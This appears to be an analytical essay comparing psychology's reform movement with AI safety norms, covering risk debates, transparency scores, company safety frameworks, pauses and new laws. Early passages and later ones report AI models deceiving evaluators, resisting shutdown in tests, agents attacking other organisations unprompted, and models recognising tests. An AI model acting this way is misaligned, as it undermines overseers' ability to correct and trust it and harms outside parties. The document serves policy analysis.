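Many researchers regard catastrophic risk as speculation. No AI has come close to wiping out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that AI Impacts' survey, by asking for the probability, may plant the idea it claims to measure. Safety advocates can now point to events as well as arguments. AIPI's account of their case mentions models that deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests. In 2026, agents attacked other organisations without being told to. These events fall far short of extinction, but they make a loss of control less hypothetical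 than it was in 2023.

People who build the systems also take the risk seriously. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. A petition can't show what the average employee thinks. Sceptics may also reply that employees benefit when their product sounds powerful, though a slowdown could cost those employees money.

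Another complaint is that attention to such risks distracts from discrimination, invasions of privacy and poor working conditions, which already hurt people. This can happen, because money and reviewers' time are limited, but it depends on the practice. A team trying to make a model misbehave can look for leaked medical records as well as advice on weapons. Reporting failures and inviting outside checks also serve both concerns. Testing only for help with weapons of mass destruction does not, so people who worry about discrimination have good reason to oppose a rule that requires nothing else.

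The last objection is that restricting access to models damages open research. University researchers can examine a model's inner workings only if they can download it, and much safety research depends on such models. If developers decide who gets access, they can keep out critics. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gives this view some support, since the company eventually published the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

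Advocates reply that nobody can recall a model after release, so a mistaken release may be permanent, while a mistaken delay lasts months. That justifies a delay when a test has found a serious danger, but not withholding models on a general suspicion. An independent body should be able to grant critics access to models that a developer restricts. The other three practices (testing, reporting failures and allowing outside checks) don't require a developer to keep anything closed.

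### Disputes that evidence can settle

Gilbert and Nosek disagreed about almost every number in the 2015 project, but both wanted psychologists to publish true findings, so they could agree on what evidence would count against them. Anderson and colleagues suggested revising the disputed plans and trying again. Several of them, including Nosek, did this with many other psychologists, and the results moved the argument forward. The explanation based on hidden conditions could also be tested, because it predicted that effects would vary from place to place. Even the dispute between Devezer and Wagenmakers was about how to reach the truth, and Wagenmakers thought they would agree on almost everything in a specific experiment.

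Some objections in machine learning are also factual. A conference could measure how much a misuse test costs a small group, or how often two reviewers agree about a paper's risks, and change its rule accordingly.

The argument over whether to prioritize catastrophic or present harms is different because no replication could settle it. Two researchers could agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and that a hiring model discriminates against women today, and still disagree about which problem to work on next. One may give great weight to future generations, and the other may think that people already suffering should be helped first.

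The disagreement also weakens peer approval (s in the adoption condition). A psychologist who shares data can expect most colleagues to see the point, even if they don't share their own. A machine-learning researcher who tests whether a model helps with bioweapons may impress one colleague, while another may think the threat is science fiction. Both would probably look more favorably on a test for whether a model leaks private data.

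## Where machine learning differs from psychology

Even if machine-learning researchers agreed on which harms matter, some of the methods that spread reform in psychology would work badly for them. The fields differ in who gets hurt, who controls the most important work, how fast that work spreads, what openness can lead to, and what researchers must prove to support a claim. Some of these differences make the methods less effective, but some help.

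### Who gets hurt

A false finding in psychology usually hurts other psychologists first. A doctoral student may spend two years trying to build on an effect that doesn't exist. This gave psychologists a selfish reason to fix the problem, although false findings can also hurt outsiders, for instance if a school adopts a programme based on one.

A researcher who releases an unsafe model may lose nothing, because the victims will usually be strangers, who may never learn that a model was involved. Since the harm falls outside the field, colleagues gain little from one another's caution, so peer approval (s in the adoption condition) is weaker. A public failure also has less effect on the field.

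Machine learning can harm people outside the field, which strengthens the case for safety laws. Governments routinely protect the public from unsafe cars and medicines, but they rarely protect researchers from one another's mistakes. In psychology too, harm to participants led to compulsory ethics review decades before anyone did much about replication.

Safety claims are a partial exception. If a published safeguard turns out not to work, the safety researchers who built on it have wasted their time, much as psychologists did when they built on findings that failed to replicate. Psychology's methods for spreading reform are therefore better suited to standards of evidence than to safety practices.

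### Who controls the work

Almost every academic psychologist needs to publish, so journal editors can make sharing data a condition of publication. The companies that build the most capable models earn their money from customers, so they can release a model without a paper, or write their own report and decide what goes into it. Conference rules, grant conditions and academic hiring criteria have less influence on these companies, but still affect university groups and company researchers who want to publish.

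*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators include where the training data came from and how much computing the training took. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

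Part of the fall comes from a change in the test. The team revised the indicators in 2025 and added companies, including xAI. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the team had to gather the information itself for six companies. Still, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies reported many tests of their models' risks, but often in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model was trained on the questions.

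Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a public ranking can discourage the worst secrecy without making any company exemplary. But five companies are weak evidence for this, and Stanford's AI institute, HAI, attributes the scores mainly to each company's own priorities. Scores ranged from 14 to 95, and a strong norm would have narrowed that range.

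### When delay costs more than approval is worth

A company that delays a release may lose customers and staff to its competitors. Suppose that this loss is c = 12 and that peer approval is worth at most s = 10 (invented numbers, in the same arbitrary units as before). Without a penalty, the tipping point is 12/10, or 120% of peers, so the company would lose more than it gains by delaying even if every other company delayed too.

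A penalty of r = 2 only makes the two sides equal, so the penalty has to be higher. With r = 3, the tipping point is (12 − 3)/10, or 90%. Delay could then survive once more than 90% of companies practised it, but it could not spread from a small start. Only a penalty above 12 would make a company delay when nobody else did.

This treats c as fixed, but the cost of delay depends on what competitors do. If a company mainly fears falling behind, delay gets cheaper as more of its rivals join in. Suppose the cost falls steadily from 12 when no rival delays to 4 when all of them do, so that c = 12 − 8x. Without a penalty, a company then delays if

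10x > 12 − 8x, or x > 67%.

In that case, an agreement among most of the companies could last without enforcement. But a company that mainly wants to get ahead gains the most from carrying on when all its rivals have stopped, so the cost of stopping won't fall. Whether voluntary agreements can work depends largely on which motive is stronger, and outsiders can't easily find out.

Many people in the industry think approval isn't enough. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' petition, which now has 1,386 signatories, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" progress. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) asks for collective action among developers, combined with government measures that change developers' incentives. In terms of the adoption condition, OpenAI is in effect asking for a higher r.

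Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes the same problem for standards of evidence. The paper proposes a code of eight principles. For example, researchers would preregister their studies and have an independent team try to refute any major safety claim. If only one laboratory adopted the code, it would take on extra work that its competitors skipped. Navaie suggests three ways to address this problem.

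- Conferences and journals could refuse important safety claims that lack the evidence.
- Funders could reserve 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims.
- Regulators and standards bodies could write the requirements into codes of practice and purchasing rules, so that compliance would help a company win contracts.

The first raises r, the second lowers c, and the third, regulation, can do both. Psychologists have tried the first two, which produced more shared data and more replications. But they reach only people who submit papers or want grants. Only regulation would affect a company that needs neither, and Navaie expects it to come too slowly to lead the way. Navaie also concedes that none of the three removes the disadvantage for a laboratory that competes purely on capability.

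Two AI companies paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

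Under the invented numbers, neither company would have paused. The loss from delay may be smaller than 12, or the companies may already fear regulators and lawsuits enough to make up for the missing penalty. Their leaders may also think pausing is right, a motive the inequality leaves out. Neither pause is a demanding test, though. OpenAI's training pause was short and followed a public embarrassment. A pause in general release, like Anthropic's, does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally. Anthropic's pause was also less than a week old in early December, too recent to show whether rivals would follow. On the day Anthropic announced it, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards for all developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argued that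 a developer who holds back alone can lose ground.

### Releases that outrun review

Psychologists can usually wait months for journal review, but people are often already using a machine-learning model before any reviewer has read about it. This weakens every rule that relies on publication, including registered reports, since few groups will wait for reviewers before they start training.

Even a direct test of danger can take too long. Anthropic (2026) describes this problem for biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

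Psychologists could repeat experiments from 2008 several years later and still learn something, because people had changed little. Machine learning models are replaced quickly, and replicating a result on a retired model provides much less evidence about its successor. Late replication is therefore less useful in machine learning, and automatic tests are more useful because developers can rerun them on each new model.

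Machine learning could apply a safety rule at a different point from psychology, when a researcher uploads a model. Researchers publish many of their downloadable models through a few websites, such as Hugging Face, which could ask for the result of a misuse test with each upload. These sites would be the closest equivalent to a journal editor, but they would have less power, because a researcher can post the files elsewhere and lose little prestige.

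### Openness and hazard

Psychologists share data so that others can check their work, and the main danger is that someone will identify a participant. A machine-learning researcher who shares a model may also enable others to do harm.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Citing fears of misuse, such as fake news, it at first released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). By the time OpenAI released the full model that November, two graduate students had already published their own model of the same size. Holding back a model that others can rebuild delays its spread by a few months at most. GPT-2 also turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode shows that staged release is practical, but not how much it helps with a dangerous model.

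The danger is now much more concrete. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before releasing it.

OpenAI and Anthropic generally keep their strongest models on their own computers and sell access to them, so they can block some requests and repair safeguards after release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes software filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions for trusted users. Selling access this way gives a company much finer control than OpenAI had over GPT-2, but it also lets the company decide which outsiders can study the model.

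Developers can let anyone download, and possibly misuse, a model while withholding much of what others need to check its safety. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba did this with their flagship models, and they averaged only 30 points in the transparency index.

Navaie's code is meant to separate the two. It compares safety research to the drug industry, where companies publish trial plans and side effects but not how to make the drug. Researchers would choose among four levels: full publication, publication with passages removed, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee with at least one independent member would sign each restriction, publicly record the kinds of material restricted, and set a date to reconsider the restriction. Anyone could challenge the decision.

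These are sensible safeguards against using danger as an excuse for secrecy, and they specify the procedure more fully than the three-tier proposal for NeurIPS. But the comparison with drugs fails when the evidence is itself the hazard. To check a claim that a model will explain how to make a toxin, a researcher needs the prompts that worked, and a criminal could use those same prompts. Machine learning therefore needs a larger exemption from psychology's data-sharing rules, and it becomes more important to invite outsiders to check the evidence in confidence.

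### Proving that something will not happen

A psychologist usually claims that an effect exists, and a few good experiments can support that claim. A developer who calls a model safe claims that it won't do something, even when users try hard to make it do so.

Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get dangerous advice, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 3,000 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that fewer than about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. If users made a million similar attempts, as many as 1,000 could work. Real attackers may also do better than the testers because they learn from one another, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

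Engineers have the same difficulty with rare disasters. Navaie cites the design target for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, showing that an airliner meets this target through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so engineers also rely on arguments about the design and its backup systems. Navaie doesn't propose this target for AI, because nobody has a full list of the ways a model can fail or data on how often each occurs.

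A structured argument of this kind is called a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls it an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation. In one example of the conclusions in practice, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says it is "very unlikely" that a model has seriously harmful aims in all kinds of situations and the company has failed to notice. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

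This makes replication less effective, because a second team that reruns the same 3,000 prompts will miss whatever the first team missed. A team that invents its own attacks is much more useful. But preregistration becomes more valuable, because a developer who has already seen the results can easily decide that a risk is low enough. Psychologists face a milder version of this problem when they try to show that an effect is negligible. They should first state the smallest effect that would matter, then collect enough data to rule it out.

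Navaie tried to measure how often safety researchers get independent checks, using a pilot study of ten papers: four on training models from human preferences, three on safety testing, two on models' inner workings and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim (95% confidence interval for the share that do: 0 to 27.8%). Nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

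Navaie coded all ten papers alone and presents the figures only as indicative. A larger study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way. The measure is also limited, because replications usually come after publication and a paper can therefore rarely cite one of its own main claim. The zero means only that these researchers didn't arrange an outside check before publication, and others may have checked the claims afterwards.

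The paper's second exercise, which scored eight well-known papers against the code, is harder to interpret. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages are between 0.75 and 1 out of 2 in three of the four groups. Under the scoring rules, a 1 means strong checking by the authors themselves, so Navaie may be right that the papers had little outside verification, even though the description of the scores is wrong.

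### Company frameworks as preregistration

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, which works somewhat like a preregistration. The company states in advance which dangerous abilities would count as crossing a threshold and what it would do in response, so outsiders can later compare its conduct with its plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of 12 companies. Eight contain conditions for halting development, and all 12 contain a policy for updating the framework.

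Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The framework reached its ninth version in July 2026. Four of the revisions show how the commitments changed.

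- In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It also dropped a fixed safety margin that it had been unable to measure.
- In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. It first applied that standard to its models in the same month.
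- In February 2026 it replaced the pledge to pause with a conditional one. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them.
- In July 2026 it clarified its threshold for AI that automates AI research. If AI greatly speeds up the work but overall progress is steady, because other factors are slowing it down, the company won't count the threshold as crossed.

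Anthropic explains these changes in a public log. It blamed the February rewrite on a collective action problem, in which the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one stopped. It had also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected.

OpenAI loosened a commitment for a similar reason. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had said it would not release a model above "medium risk", but in April 2025 said it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. In this case peer behaviour works against safety, because one company's lapse lets another lower its own standard. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework again.

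Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic could reply that it published each change and the reasons for it, whereas researchers who published early preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* rarely disclosed every departure from their plans.

That reply is fair as far as disclosure goes. But a psychologist who changes an analysis only makes a finding less trustworthy, whereas a company that removes a pledge to pause also removes a protection. Registered reports also give a journal editor a say over changes, while Anthropic's own board approves changes to the framework after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. The policy now provides for outside review of some risk reports and, about once a year, an outside check on whether the company followed its procedures.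 These reviews make outsiders more likely to notice a departure but don't give them the power to prevent it.

The frameworks have still had some effect. Anthropic says its own led it to build better filters against weapons advice, and OpenAI tightened its controls when it judged that Astra might cross the critical threshold. The frameworks also spread without any legal requirement. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months, although Google DeepMind dates its first version to May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's. Google DeepMind has since published three more versions. Companies evidently copy one another's safety practices as long as the burden is moderate.

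### Legal duties

Psychologists carried out most of their reform without legislation. Apart from ethics review, the law generally required none of the practices the reformers wanted. But developers of the largest AI models now have legal duties to test and disclose.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and must also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

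California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company can choose its own thresholds, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

The size of the penalty matters. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's is $1 million per violation. If obeying a rule meant a delay that cost $100 million (an invented figure), California's fine could not change the company's decision by itself, but the EU's could if the company thought it had more than a one in six chance of paying the maximum.

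One objection to using law is that legal duties can displace professional norms, so that people may do only what the rules require. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in 2000 that more parents then came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price, and that lateness remained higher after the centres dropped the fine.

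The adoption condition shows when a weak law could be worse than none. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an easy precaution takes effort c = 4 and approval is worth s = 10, so the practice survives once more than 40% of peers follow it. A weak law adds a penalty of r = 1, but colleagues now see the precaution as a legal matter, and s falls to 2. Approval and the penalty then add up to at most 3, which is less than c, so the practice dies out.

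The objection is much weaker for burdensome precautions. When delay means a loss of 12 and approval is worth at most 10, no norm can survive on its own, so the law has none to displace. Laws have also mostly built on voluntary norms rather than displacing them. GovAI describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

So far, the companies have kept their voluntary frameworks alongside the legal ones. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets the Californian and European requirements, and said that its older framework still included practices beyond what the law requires. This is the company's own account, and a voluntary document is easier to weaken once another one satisfies the regulator. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after California's law took effect, but the law was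 no substitute for the pledge because it didn't require such a pause, and Anthropic complained that governments were doing too little.

Displacement is a more serious worry among researchers these laws don't cover. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and the university group's protein model would need only a tiny fraction of either, so neither law would make the group test it for misuse. If the group's members conclude that safety is a job for companies with legal departments, the laws could weaken a norm among people they don't penalize.
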